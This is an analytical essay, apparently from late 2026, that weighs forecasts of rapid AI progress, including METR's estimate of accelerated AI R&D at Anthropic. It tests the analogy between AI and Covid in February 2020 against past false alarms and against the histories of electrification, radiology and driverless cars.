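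When OpenAI introduced the test in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% that December, and GPT-5.4 scored 83.0% in March 2026. Two equally good professionals would each score a little over 50%, because ties count for both. On this test, AI therefore went from roughly level with the experts to well ahead of them in six months.

The GDPval results are strong evidence against the idea that AI has improved only at code. The tasks would take an expert about seven hours on average, similar to the length of the METR software tasks that the best models completed half the time that winter. The comparison is loose, since an AI can beat a colleague's draft and still make a mistake that a client would sue over. In GDPval, the AI also receives a finished brief and the relevant files, while a real accountant spends part of those seven hours finding out what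 the client wants and which documents are missing.

GDPval is of little use for predicting how fast AI will progress. Its scores can't keep doubling because they stop at 100%, and AI wins 83% of the comparisons, which leaves little room to show improvement.

METR's November tests covered the work that GDPval leaves out. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at designing evaluations, and perhaps at scoring arguments too. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

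### Faster progress at Anthropic

If AI speeds up AI research, extrapolating past trends will underestimate progress. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 looking for signs of such a speedup. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

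Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

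METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this figure substantially uncertain. If progress is now 1.9 times the old rate, as estimated, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

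Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, and METR was free to share its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions existed. But outsiders can't check most of the reasoning and must largely take METR's word for the estimate, which is unusual for an organisation that publishes the data and code behind its main chart.

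The part that Anthropic let METR publish can be read in more than one way. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and suggested that Anthropic had made one large jump with its Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Anyone who fits a single line through a jump will overestimate the growth that follows.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the estimate as a sign that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people, could be less than a year away. He calls this a naive extrapolation. It requires more than a single doubling of the pace of progress. A milestone four years away at the old rate would be two years away at twice that rate, or a year and a half away if the rate doubled again after the first year. METR measured something like the first doubling. It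 found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a second, which is some reason to expect one but much weaker evidence than observing it would be.

News reports also overstated the scope of the finding. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens with the claim that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning METR's restriction to well-specified tasks.

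### How far ahead, and for which work

Shumer's forecast runs from tasks lasting days in early 2027 to tasks lasting months in early 2029. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, a seven-month doubling time gives 39 hours (about five working days) after one year, 129 hours (about three weeks) after two and 424 hours (about two and a half months) after three. His most alarming numbers therefore come from the slower, seven-month trend. A four-month doubling time would give more than two weeks, more than four months and about three years.

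The two trends differ by a factor of 2.4 after one year, about the same as the uncertainty in METR's better measurements. They differ by a factor of 14 after three years and 86 after five. For well-specified software tasks, the record supports extrapolating about a year ahead, allowing for the forecast to be several times too high or too low. It favors the faster trend, since the seven-month trend has been too slow in every comparison since early 2025. Beyond two years, the forecast depends on the choice of doubling time. A forecaster in 2026 also can't exclude a plateau by 2028, because an S-curve could give very little warning before it flattens.

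Forecasters can probably treat mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the work much like software, but the horizons in those fields may be much longer or shorter, so someone has to measure the starting point. In the professions that GDPval covers, forecasters can reasonably expect AI to get better at producing documents from a complete brief, but the benchmark doesn't provide a doubling time for longer or vaguer assignments.

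No trend yet exists to extrapolate for work that depends on judgement, such as deciding which research to pursue or whether a client should sue. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish. Shumer's prediction that law will follow programming after about a year requires a trend of this kind.

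## Is AI in the position of Covid in February 2020?

Shumer opens his essay by asking readers to remember February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and stockpiling toilet paper looked eccentric. About three weeks later, he writes, the entire world had changed. He thinks AI is now in the same "this seems overblown" phase. That comparison contains four claims, any of which could be true without the others:

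- AI is growing exponentially.
- Most people are not paying attention.
- The few who watch closely are right about what is coming.
- The change will be sudden and reach everyone.

Shumer makes all four claims, though he wavered on suddenness in the interview that TBPN Digest summarised. In his September 2025 essay, Schrittwieser makes all but the claim about suddenness. He recalled that politicians and journalists kept treating the pandemic as a remote possibility long after the trend had made its scale obvious, and he thought commentators were repeating the mistake with AI. He expected 2026 to be a pivotal year for AI in the economy, which would be fast, but much slower than a change within three weeks.

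The comparison predates both essays. In *What will March 2020 for AI look like?*, a talk at a forecasting conference in June 2024, Patel (2024) asked when everybody would suddenly notice AI, and an audience member said AI was at the equivalent of January 2020. Around the start of 2025, Patel himself put it at late February 2020. Thirteen months later, Shumer also chose February.

In *A.I.'s pandemic moment*, Read notes that enthusiasts were asking one another in early 2025 whether they could "feel the A.G.I." and, a year later, were recalling the week the National Basketball Association shut down. He thinks the pandemic appealed to them as a comparison because everyone had lived through it, and because the world afterwards was worse but still recognisable. That may well explain why the comparison caught on, but it doesn't show that the comparison is a good guide.

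### When a comparison is evidence

Someone who argues from analogy infers that because two things share some features, they will share another. The inference is good only if the shared features are the ones that produced the outcome.

Early in the Covid pandemic, one difference between Covid and SARS mattered more than all their similarities. SARS was the natural comparison in January 2020 because it was also caused by a new coronavirus, also emerged in China and also alarmed the world. It infected about 8,100 people in 2002 and 2003, killed 774 and then stopped. Anyone who expected the new virus to stop too could cite the similarities. But health workers had stopped SARS by isolating the sick, which worked because patients were most infectious when they were already very ill. People with Covid could infect others before they had symptoms, so isolating the sick was not enough.

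### How an epidemic grows

The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of people each infected person infects. Most early estimates for Covid were between 2 and 3. If *R* is 3 and each round of infection takes five days, one case leads to 3 more, then 9, 27 and 81, and new cases double about every three days.

The virus gradually runs out of people to infect. If *R*₀ is the reproduction number when everyone is susceptible, and *s* is the share of people who still are, then

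*R* = *R*₀ × *s*

With an *R*₀ of 3, each case causes 1.5 others when half the population is immune, and only one when two thirds are. As immunity rises further, each round of infections is smaller than the last. People can also lower *R* by keeping apart. If they cut their contacts by 70%, it drops from 3 to 0.9 even if nobody is immune, and 1,000 infections lead to 900 and then 810.

*AI Is Not Covid* objects to the comparison on these grounds. John Coogan, who co-hosts TBPN, published it on the day he interviewed Shumer. He writes that Covid cases followed a logistic curve because there are only 8 billion people to infect. Epidemics do flatten, although Covid came in waves rather than one smooth curve. A commenter at Latent Space, a newsletter about AI, replied angrily to a similar argument, saying that the numbers had levelled off because people heeded the warnings. The equation above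 includes both mechanisms, but in the spring of 2020 changes in behaviour accounted for most of the slowdown, since few people were immune yet.

The eventual ceiling was too distant to be reassuring in February 2020, though. By the end of that month the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted about 85,000 cases, so cases could still grow more than 90,000-fold. Coogan thinks AI has even more room to grow. He measures this by energy, and notes that humanity is 13 orders of magnitude short of using the whole output of a star. A ceiling that distant doesn't help forecast AI in 2028. The important difference is that epidemiologists knew roughly where Covid's ceiling was and why, while nobody knows where AI's is.

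AI also grows for different reasons than a virus does. An infected person infects others without paying for it or deciding to, whereas a company that wants a more capable model has to buy chips and electricity, hire researchers and hope that their ideas work. If keeping up the pace meant that investment had to double every year from more than $1 trillion in 2026, it would exceed $8 trillion in 2029, about a quarter of annual US output. Investors would probably refuse to keep doubling their spending long before then, unless AI was earning enormous sums or better methods had made the extra spending unnecessary.

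AI's closest parallel to contagion is its use in AI research, where each generation of models helps to build the next. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this feedback has begun, but they don't yet show whether each round will bring a larger improvement than the last or a smaller one, as in an epidemic with *R* below 1.

A simpler difficulty, which Patel raised in 2024, is that whether AI is exponential "depends on what you're putting on the y-axis". For Covid, the y-axis was the number of infected people. A known fraction of them would need a hospital bed, so multiplying cases by that fraction gave the number of beds needed. Nobody has a comparable number for converting METR's task lengths into lost jobs.

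AI's measured abilities were still growing exponentially in November 2026, at least on well-specified tasks, so the claim about growth has held up well. But the evidence for it comes entirely from AI. Covid's growth came from a mechanism that AI mostly lacks, so the comparison gives us no extra reason to expect AI's growth to last.

### Three weeks or twenty-eight months

If cases double every three days, they double seven times in three weeks, which multiplies them by 128. AI's time horizon has lately doubled about every four months, so the same growth would take 28 months. Counted from his essay, the equivalent of Shumer's three weeks would end in June 2028. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would take just over four years.

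Much of the fear in February 2020 came from how quickly infections multiplied during any delay. A government that hesitated for a week faced five times as many infections, and one that hesitated for a month could face a thousand times as many. With a four-month doubling time, AI's time horizon takes more than nine months to grow as much as infections did in a week, and it grows by only 19% in a month. Shumer bases his urgency on a comparison with a process about forty times as fast. An accountant who puts off trying AI until next month has lost very little.

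AI's slower doubling also means that he wasn't necessarily wrong just because no equivalent of March 2020 has arrived in the ten months since he posted. Ten months is two and a half doublings of the time horizon, which corresponds to about a week of the pandemic. By the same conversion, AI could still have been in its February thirteen months after Patel said it was, because only ten days of pandemic time had passed.

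That defence makes the comparison useless for predicting when the upheaval will come, because it would fit a wait of weeks or of years. Patel, for example, gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040 in an interview with the Limitless Podcast about his book on AI from 2019 to 2025. Somebody could accept that forecast, with its 40% chance of waiting more than fourteen years for AGI, and still believe that AI was in the position of Covid in late February 2020. August, who passed Patel's line on to his readers, added that he didn't think Patel meant three weeks, but Shumer gave his readers no such warning.

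### Who was paying attention

People in early 2020 had heard of the virus. China's lockdown of Wuhan, a city of about 11 million, on 23 January was news everywhere. But most people outside Asia didn't believe the virus concerned them. Calcaterra recorded the change as it happened in *The Pandemic Diary February 10-March 18*. On 28 February Japan's baseball league said it would play its remaining spring training games in empty stadiums, and the virus began to feel "much more real" to him than an epidemic deep inside China had. On 3 March he heard that Costco had run out of toilet paper and thought it odd, since he had seen full shelves that day.

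Newspapers and investors were slow too. August looked for early front-page stories about Covid in the New York Times and found one from 22 February, about three weeks before schools closed. The S&P 500 index of US shares reached a record on 19 February, then fell 34% by 23 March.

Investors behaved very differently in February 2026 than in February 2020. Shumer writes in his original opening, which Read quotes in full, that "the stock market was doing great" in February 2020. But the $1 trillion fall in software shares that he cites later in the essay means that many investors were already taking AI seriously. Airline and cruise line shares had not fallen like that by mid-February 2020.

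Shumer's claim that few people had used the best models has better support. Coogan agrees that many outsiders were still judging AI by pictures of hands with six fingers. Weeks, a communications director who covers AI at work, concedes the same in *Fact checking AI claims* and reports that 14% of workers used generative AI every day. Weeks uses this figure to show that change is slow, but it fits Shumer's complaint about neglect equally well.

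By the autumn, though, nobody could say that the public was ignoring AI. On 14 September President Trump called concern about its risks a "hoax", as Global News reported in *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”* (2026), and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy". Presidents don't usually denounce worries that no one has. (He had used the word "hoax" in February 2020 too, about his opponents' criticism of how he was handling the virus. Admirers of the comparison may enjoy the echo, but his choice of word had nothing to do with how the virus spread, so it proves nothing about AI.)

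Even when the claim about inattention was true, it was weak support for the forecast, because every warning that turns out to be overblown also seemed overblown at first. If, to use invented numbers, 80% of true warnings and 95% of false ones initially met with disbelief, then meeting disbelief should make a writer slightly less confident. Weeks rightly objects that the comparison makes scepticism feel like "dangerous denial". A reader who remembers laughing at people for stockpiling toilet paper may accept the next warning out of embarrassment.

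### What close observers said in early 2020

The memory of February 2020 usually has experts in it who saw everything coming. Some did, but the dated record is much less tidy:

| Date in 2020 | Who | What they said or did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Epidemiologists at Imperial College London | Estimated 1,723 cases in Wuhan, when China had confirmed 41 | The outbreak was indeed far larger than the official count |
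| 19 February | Investors | Drove the S&P 500 to a record | It fell 34% in under five weeks |
| 20 February | Good Judgment's superforecasters | Gave a 3% chance of more than 200,000 reported cases a month later | The WHO reported 234,073 on 20 March |
| 24 February | Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist | Expected 40% to 70% of people worldwide to catch it within a year | Too high for one year, partly because people cut their contacts |
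| 25 February | Nancy Messonnier of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Called spread within the US a question of when, not if | Schools across the country closed in mid-March |
| 25 February | Larry Kudlow, Trump's economic adviser | Called containment "pretty close to airtight" | The virus was already spreading undetected |
| 29 February | Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious-disease expert | Saw no need yet to change daily habits, but warned that this could change | Two weeks later officials were asking people to stay at home |

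The epidemiologists who calculated the size of the outbreak did best. Imperial's team estimated it from the number of infected travellers found abroad and the number of people flying out of Wuhan. The superforecasters, who are famous for their calibration, did badly. Their 3% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.94, where 1 is the worst possible. Fauci followed the outbreak as closely as anyone, but his advice was out of date within a fortnight.

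In *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (2026), Om Malik, who has written about technology for decades, prefers a version of the comparison that he heard from a friend. He remembers Covid as science done in public, with reversals, competing claims and confident predictions that failed. On that reading, AI does resemble Covid, because everybody is declaring the results of an experiment that hasn't finished. But he goes too far when he adds that nobody knows anything. Imperial's estimate could have been several times too high or too low, and it was still far more useful than the official number.

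Some people who saw the danger of Covid kept quiet. In *On “armchair epidemiology”*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2020) apologised in March to a friend who had emailed him on 4 February and whose parents now both had Covid. Aaronson had been too afraid of ridicule to warn people properly. Shumer describes a similar fear, saying that the honest version of his views sounds as if he has lost his mind. Aaronson's regret is a good reason for people to voice their warnings, but it doesn't show which warnings are right.

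Outsiders could believe the epidemiologists because of Wuhan. By the end of January 2020 anyone could see what the virus did to a large modern city, and people in Milan or New York were just as vulnerable. The analogy with AI depends on whether AI has a comparable early case. When someone at Patel's talk suggested that ChatGPT was AI's March 2020, Patel replied that even the Wuhan lockdown had been a more serious sign for Covid than ChatGPT was for AI.

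Shumer's early case is programming, where the change "happened to me first". This is the best example available, but it has two weaknesses. First, lawyers may be less susceptible than programmers, because a computer can test code but not legal advice. Second, the worst hasn't happened even to programmers. Young programmers are finding fewer openings, but most programmers still have jobs. Shumer could point only to an engineer with some free time, which is much weaker evidence of harm than the full hospitals an epidemiologist could point to in January 2020.

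People who watched AI closely have so far been right about its abilities, though several, including Cotra, were too cautious. Their predictions of mass unemployment have not yet come true. Similarly, epidemiologists in 2020 were good at predicting infections, but their models gave them little insight into whether workers would ever return to the office five days a week.

Experts also disagree far more about AI than about epidemics. Patel pointed out that people can argue about the fatality rate of Ebola, but their estimates won't differ by orders of magnitude, as estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe do. So telling readers to trust the close observers doesn't help much without specifying which observers to trust.

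### Alarms that came to little

February 2020 is the alarm that everyone remembers. To learn how much an alarm is worth, we also need to count the ones that people have forgotten:

- In 1976 a new swine flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey. The US government vaccinated about 45 million people against an epidemic that never came, and several hundred of them developed a rare paralysing illness.
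- In 2003 SARS spread to more than two dozen countries and then stopped.
- In 2005 the United Nations' coordinator for avian flu said that a pandemic could kill between 5 and 150 million people. By 2025 the WHO had recorded about 1,000 human cases of the H5N1 strain, nearly half of them fatal.
- In 2009 the H1N1 flu did become a pandemic, but researchers led by the CDC estimated that it killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. The WHO's estimate for Covid's first two years is 14.9 million.
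- In September 2014 the CDC projected that Ebola could cause up to 1.4 million cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by the following January if nothing changed. The whole epidemic had about 28,600.

The WHO had declared five international health emergencies before Covid, beginning with H1N1, and none led to a disaster on the same scale. Someone who reacted to each declaration as if it were February 2020 would have been wrong five times out of six. That might still be a sensible policy if the precaution is buying a bag of rice, for the same reason that a $20 subscription is worth buying on a small chance, but it would be a very bad policy if it meant selling a house each time.

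These cases don't all count against the people who raised the alarm. The CDC's Ebola projection was explicitly about what would happen without more help, and help came. Health workers stopped SARS with isolation and quarantine. A warning that leads people to prevent what it warned of looks foolish afterwards, as the angry commenter at Latent Space understood. H5N1 could still cause a pandemic. So the base rate is low, but not as low as one in six, because some of the warnings that seem to have failed helped prevent what they predicted.

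Read recalls a claim from the excitement of 2023 that AI would "nuke the bottom third of performers in jobs done on computers" within 24 months. It didn't, and hardly anyone brings it up. He counts at least two earlier rounds of hype and backlash since ChatGPT and predicted that the one Shumer belongs to would fade by early 2027, as people learned what agents couldn't do. But AI has become more capable with each round, whereas false alarms about flu don't make the next virus more contagious. The models behind the hype of 2023 were early versions of the ones that now write most of the laboratories' code.

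### Neglect and overreaction

People who remember Covid as a disaster that the authorities ignored will hear Shumer's comparison as a call to act, but many others remember closed schools and think the authorities did too much. Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026) reported on 2 October that US Vice President JD Vance had likened the frenzy over AI, and attempts to regulate it, to the official response to the pandemic, presumably as a criticism. Two weeks earlier, *AI Panic and COVID* (2026), published by the conservative American site The Patriot Post, had drawn the same parallel to argue for "a pause on the AI panic". Shumer wants to be heard outside his own circle, but his comparison helps to persuade people who already favour early action and may harden the opposition of everyone else.

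Patel's 2024 talk is more useful because he examines which parts of the response went wrong. He blames a few early mistakes for much of what followed. The CDC insisted on making its own test and contaminated it, while regulators kept private laboratories from making theirs. The US therefore couldn't trace infections while they were still few, and had to fall back on lockdowns. Patel suggests that the equivalent mistake in AI would be letting a rival steal a leading model, which could start a race in which anyone who is careful falls behind.

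He also tried out what he called an edgy hypothesis, that pausing AI development would be like China's zero-Covid policy. On this view, a pause would do harm and only delay the inevitable, so the effort should go into the equivalent of a vaccine, a method for keeping superintelligence under control. But New Zealand also kept the virus out for well over a year, and by the time it spread there most adults had been able to get vaccinated, so far fewer of them died than if it had arrived in 2020. Delay helps a great deal if somebody finishes the vaccine in the meantime. The comparison therefore supports delaying AI to allow time for research into controlling it at least as well as it supports racing ahead. Which is wiser depends on how fast that research is going, and we can't learn that from Covid.

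One audience member drew the more modest lesson that governments should be able to respond to an AI emergency even if they never agree to a pause. Before airports were shut down in 2020, many people had assumed it was impossible. Patel thought the argument made sense.

### A virus needs nobody's permission

In *Love It If We Made It*, M. G. Siegler, a technology writer and former venture investor, thinks the pandemic is "not a great analogy" because it happened so much faster. He expects AI to change the world more than Covid did in the long run, but not in two weeks or two months, and for many jobs not even in two years. He suggests that climate change may be a closer match.

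Siegler also took Shumer's advice and had Claude write a reply in his own style. Claude wrote, "The virus didn't need a Substack," which made Siegler laugh, and he admitted that Claude's text might have shaped his own. Pavón, who teaches AI law, says in very similar words that Covid "didn't need a 5,000-word essay to convince you it was real", so the two are best counted as one argument.

Covid was invisible to most people for weeks, and those who saw it coming did have to write essays about it, so the contrary claim is historically mistaken. On 10 March 2020 Tomas Pueyo, an education-technology executive with no training in epidemiology, published an online essay called "Coronavirus: Why You Must Act Now". He argued from exponential growth that the true number of cases was far above the official one, and the essay received roughly 40 million views in about nine days. An emergency doctor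 at Patel's talk, who had worked in New York at Covid's peak, said that some people wouldn't believe it even then.

Claude and Pavón also find Shumer's advice laughably modest for someone who expects a catastrophe. But the advice Americans got in February 2020 was modest too. They were told to wash their hands, and Messonnier suggested asking their children's schools about plans for closure. One household can often take only small precautions, however large the danger.

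Pavón's better point is that AI has to pass through markets, procurement and liability rules, and a virus doesn't. Institutions could slow Covid, as South Korea did with early testing, but only by acting. The virus reached hospitals even if their managers did nothing in March 2020, whereas a hospital won't get AI unless its managers act to adopt it. Even at a normal pace for a bank, adoption is much slower than the spread of a virus. Weeks gives the example of Morgan Stanley, which began piloting an AI assistant for its financial advisers in 2021 and finished introducing it in 2023.

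That protection is incomplete, because other people's decisions to use AI can affect those who don't use it. An illustrator who refuses to use AI still loses work if her clients start using it. But clients still have to choose it, and they do so at different times, so the damage is spread over years and reaches some occupations long before others.

Coogan uses examples from his friends' lives to show how uneven AI's effects would be. A surgeon's patients still want him to perform the operation, and parents aren't ready to leave their children with a humanoid robot. Covid could infect anyone, so it made sense to warn everyone, but he thinks February 2026 was the wrong time for people whose work is far from software to change course. One of his readers called AI "reverse COVID" because it threatens people who work through a screen and mostly spares those who work with their hands. Patel had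 observed in 2024 that Covid required something of every citizen from the first day, and he couldn't think of anything comparable that AI would require of the average person.

Defenders can reply that the comparison is about people ignoring a trend, not about the kind of harm. That is a good defence of Schrittwieser, who used the comparison to criticise commentators, but not of Shumer, who described offices closing and children coming home and then told his readers to expect something bigger.

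People could still react to AI suddenly, as they did to Covid. Infections had been doubling for weeks before March 2020, but overnight everybody knew that everybody else knew. The audience member who placed AI in January said that in February 2020 people who understood were looking at one another and wondering whether it was all right to say so yet, and then the NBA stopped playing. Once one large organisation had closed, the rest could easily follow. Employers could act together over AI in the same way, for example in a recession, when cutting staff is normal and no manager has to go first. Patel also described the opposite possibility. Self-driving cars arrived after years of hype and people simply stopped talking about them, and he could imagine the same happening with AGI.

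By December 2026 AI had not changed life suddenly or for everyone. US unemployment was still low, and the clearest losses were among young people in a few occupations. Covid had put more than 20 million Americans out of work by the end of April 2020, about ten weeks after the stock market's peak.

*The Day It Becomes Obvious* (2026), an essay published in the same month as Shumer's, did predict a date range. It said that AI's equivalent of 11 March 2020, when the WHO declared a pandemic and the NBA suspended its season, would come between late 2026 and mid-2027. No day in 2026 has come close yet, but the period has only just begun. To grade the prediction, people would have to agree in advance on what counts, such as three of the world's ten largest economies announcing emergency measures over AI within the same week.

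## Other historical comparisons

Most of the comparisons people make between AI and things other than Covid suggest slower change. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Technology executives often cite radiologists, who still have jobs ten years after a famous prediction that AI would outdo them. Other people cite driverless cars or the many earlier forecasts about AI itself.

Each comparison puts AI in a reference class, a set of similar past cases, but AI belongs to many such classes. It is a general-purpose technology like electricity, a software product like a web browser, a threat to particular professions, and an invention that enthusiasts have been promising since the 1950s. A forecaster who picks electricity will expect the effects to take decades, while one who picks the web browser will expect them to take a few years. No formula identifies the right class, a difficulty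 known as the reference class problem.

Forecasters who look at past cases can still reach very bold conclusions. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, call this method "the outside view" and give the inventor Ray Kurzweil as an example. He put AI in a class with transistors, hard drives and network capacity, all of which had improved exponentially, and inferred that AI would do the same.

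### Electrification

The light bulb dates from 1879, but by 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery. The economic historian Paul David used these figures in a 1990 article to explain why computers had raised productivity so little. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* applies his argument to AI.

Factories electrified much faster after 1900. The share of electric motors, calculated from figures in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, was 4.5% in 1899, 25% in 1909, 55% in 1919 and 82% in 1929. Summarizing David's work, Buteau notes in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* that the share took about forty years from the first power stations to reach half.

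Factory owners also had to learn how to use electric motors well. *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* describes three stages. At first, a large motor replaced the steam engine or water wheel and turned the same long shafts and belts. Later, owners divided the machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and a smaller motor. In the last stage, every machine had its own motor, so owners could arrange the machines to suit the work instead of crowding them around a shaft. Manufacturing productivity grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year.

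The usual reply is that firms can adopt software without rebuilding a factory. Suppose that factories last forty years, their ages are evenly spread, and owners install motors only when they build a new one. Half the factories will have motors after twenty years. If firms instead replace their software every four years, half will have the new software after two years. AI users also mostly avoid the problem of power supply. In 1899 factories had to generate the electricity for 63% of their motor power themselves, whereas a company can rent AI from another firm's data centre on the day it decides to try it.

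AI has spread faster than electric motors did. A quarter of US workplaces use it four years after ChatGPT came out, while motors took nearly thirty years to supply a quarter of factory power. But a workplace counts as a user even if only one employee ever opens a chatbot. Narayanan's older estimate, that AI took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours, is more comparable to motors' share of factory power, and it is similar to that share in 1899.

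The reply explains why buildings wouldn't delay adoption, but habit still would. A law firm that gives every lawyer a chatbot but otherwise works as before has done roughly what a factory owner did by attaching one big motor to the old shafts. Software makes that step quick, but how long the later steps will take is uncertain. We can't infer it from the forty years, because that number was partly an accident.

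Armstrong and Sotala propose a useful test for such numbers, which is to ask whether the pattern would still hold if history had gone a little differently. If power companies had covered American cities by 1890, factories would probably have electrified sooner, so forty years is not a fixed interval for general-purpose technologies.

The history of electricity also weakens the argument for calm that some people base on it. In 1915, after decades of disappointing productivity, someone could have concluded that electric motors didn't matter much. The fastest productivity growth of the whole period came a few years later.

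### Radiology

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would outdo radiologists within five years. The New Republic reports that he added, "It might be 10 years", so his prediction was a little more hedged than people remember, though ten years have now passed too. He did not hedge his advice to stop training radiologists.

AI tools for radiology arrived by the time forecasters had predicted. In 2017, a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than a panel of radiologists. By early 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, three quarters of them for radiology, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology—Without Replacing Radiologists*.

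Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, in Works in Progress, explains why AI has changed radiology less than expected. Most AI models look for one problem in one kind of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a day's work. Their accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital. Older software for reading mammograms did well in trials, and by 2010 doctors were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. But in a study of 43 clinics, the seven that adopted it performed 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer.

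The number of active radiologists in the US grew by about 10% in ten years, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reports much faster growth of 55% at the Mayo Clinic, but one famous hospital is a poor guide to the national trend. Young doctors mostly ignored Hinton's advice. US hospitals offered 1,241 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2026 and filled 97.6% of them, according to *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (Synthesis Health, 2026).

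*Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer imaging technicians than would be expected for a region of its size. These technicians operate the scanners, whereas Hinton's prediction was about the doctors who interpret the images. The shortage is not evidence against his prediction, because if AI read every scan cheaply, hospitals would probably order more scans and need more technicians to perform them.

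Demand also affects how many radiologists are needed. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI did all the interpretation, 64 radiologists could do the work of 100, and the amount of work would have to grow by 56% to keep all 100 busy. Imaging per insured American grew by a similar amount, 60%, between 2000 and 2008, even though the switch from film to digital images had made each scan quicker to read. The 36% is probably too low for a typical radiologist, though. A reader of Mousa's article pointed out that the study counted meals as part of the working day and included specialists who perform procedures. If the true share were 60%, the work would have to grow by 150%.

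The law also protects radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the government health programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and Works in Progress quotes insurance contracts that exclude diagnoses made by software alone. The head of New York City's public hospitals thinks AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", a claim that AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk -- it moves it to patients* disputes. If he is right, radiology mainly shows what happens to a profession with legal protection, and copywriters should not find it very reassuring. If demand and the variety of the work matter more than the law, the comparison extends to many other jobs. Hospitals' purchases fit the second explanation somewhat better. A market report described in Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology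 Market Outlook* (2026) found that hospitals are buying AI because they are short of radiologists, not to replace them. But it also found that the tools that spread are those insurers pay for.

Hinton told Lohr in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He was franker in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* in June 2026, where he admitted that he hadn't known what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the job on a former student who interpreted scans all day and "didn't particularly like people". He had also overlooked that cheaper scans lead to more scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all of them eventually, but doesn't know whether there will be more radiologists or fewer. He thinks call centres are different, because people won't complain much more just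 because complaining gets easier.

That improves on the original forecast, although "right direction, wrong timing" is very hard to disprove without a new date. The economist Joshua Gans, who heard the 2016 remarks, did better at the time. He and his co-authors looked into radiologists' work and listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term, such as choosing which image to take and overruling the machine. They left open whether radiologists would fill those roles.

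Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, have both used radiologists to reassure people about other jobs. The case supports a narrower conclusion, that AI can do one part of a job well for a decade without reducing the number of jobs. Christoph Herpfer, an economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, says most jobs should be reasonably safe in the medium run as long as AI doesn't leap to something like AGI. The alarmed essayists expect that leap, so the fact that radiologists did well for a decade is weak evidence against them.

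### Driverless cars

In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to ride in driverless cars within five years. Ford promised in 2016 to have a car without a steering wheel in commercial service by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk said more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. None of these predictions came true on time. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the general public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

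Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." (November 2026). Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. This record is excellent but small in scale, since Americans drive about 270 million miles every 45 minutes. Americans die on the roads about once per 80 million miles, so Waymo's total is too small for a reliable comparison of deaths. Waymo's cars also still have trouble in rare situations, and in November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure.

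The forecasters had seen cars that could drive themselves most of the time. Suppose an early car makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles, and engineers halve the rate every year. The car will impress people on short rides, but it will take ten years to reach one mistake per million miles. A forecaster who judges by those rides will be a decade early, even if progress never slows.

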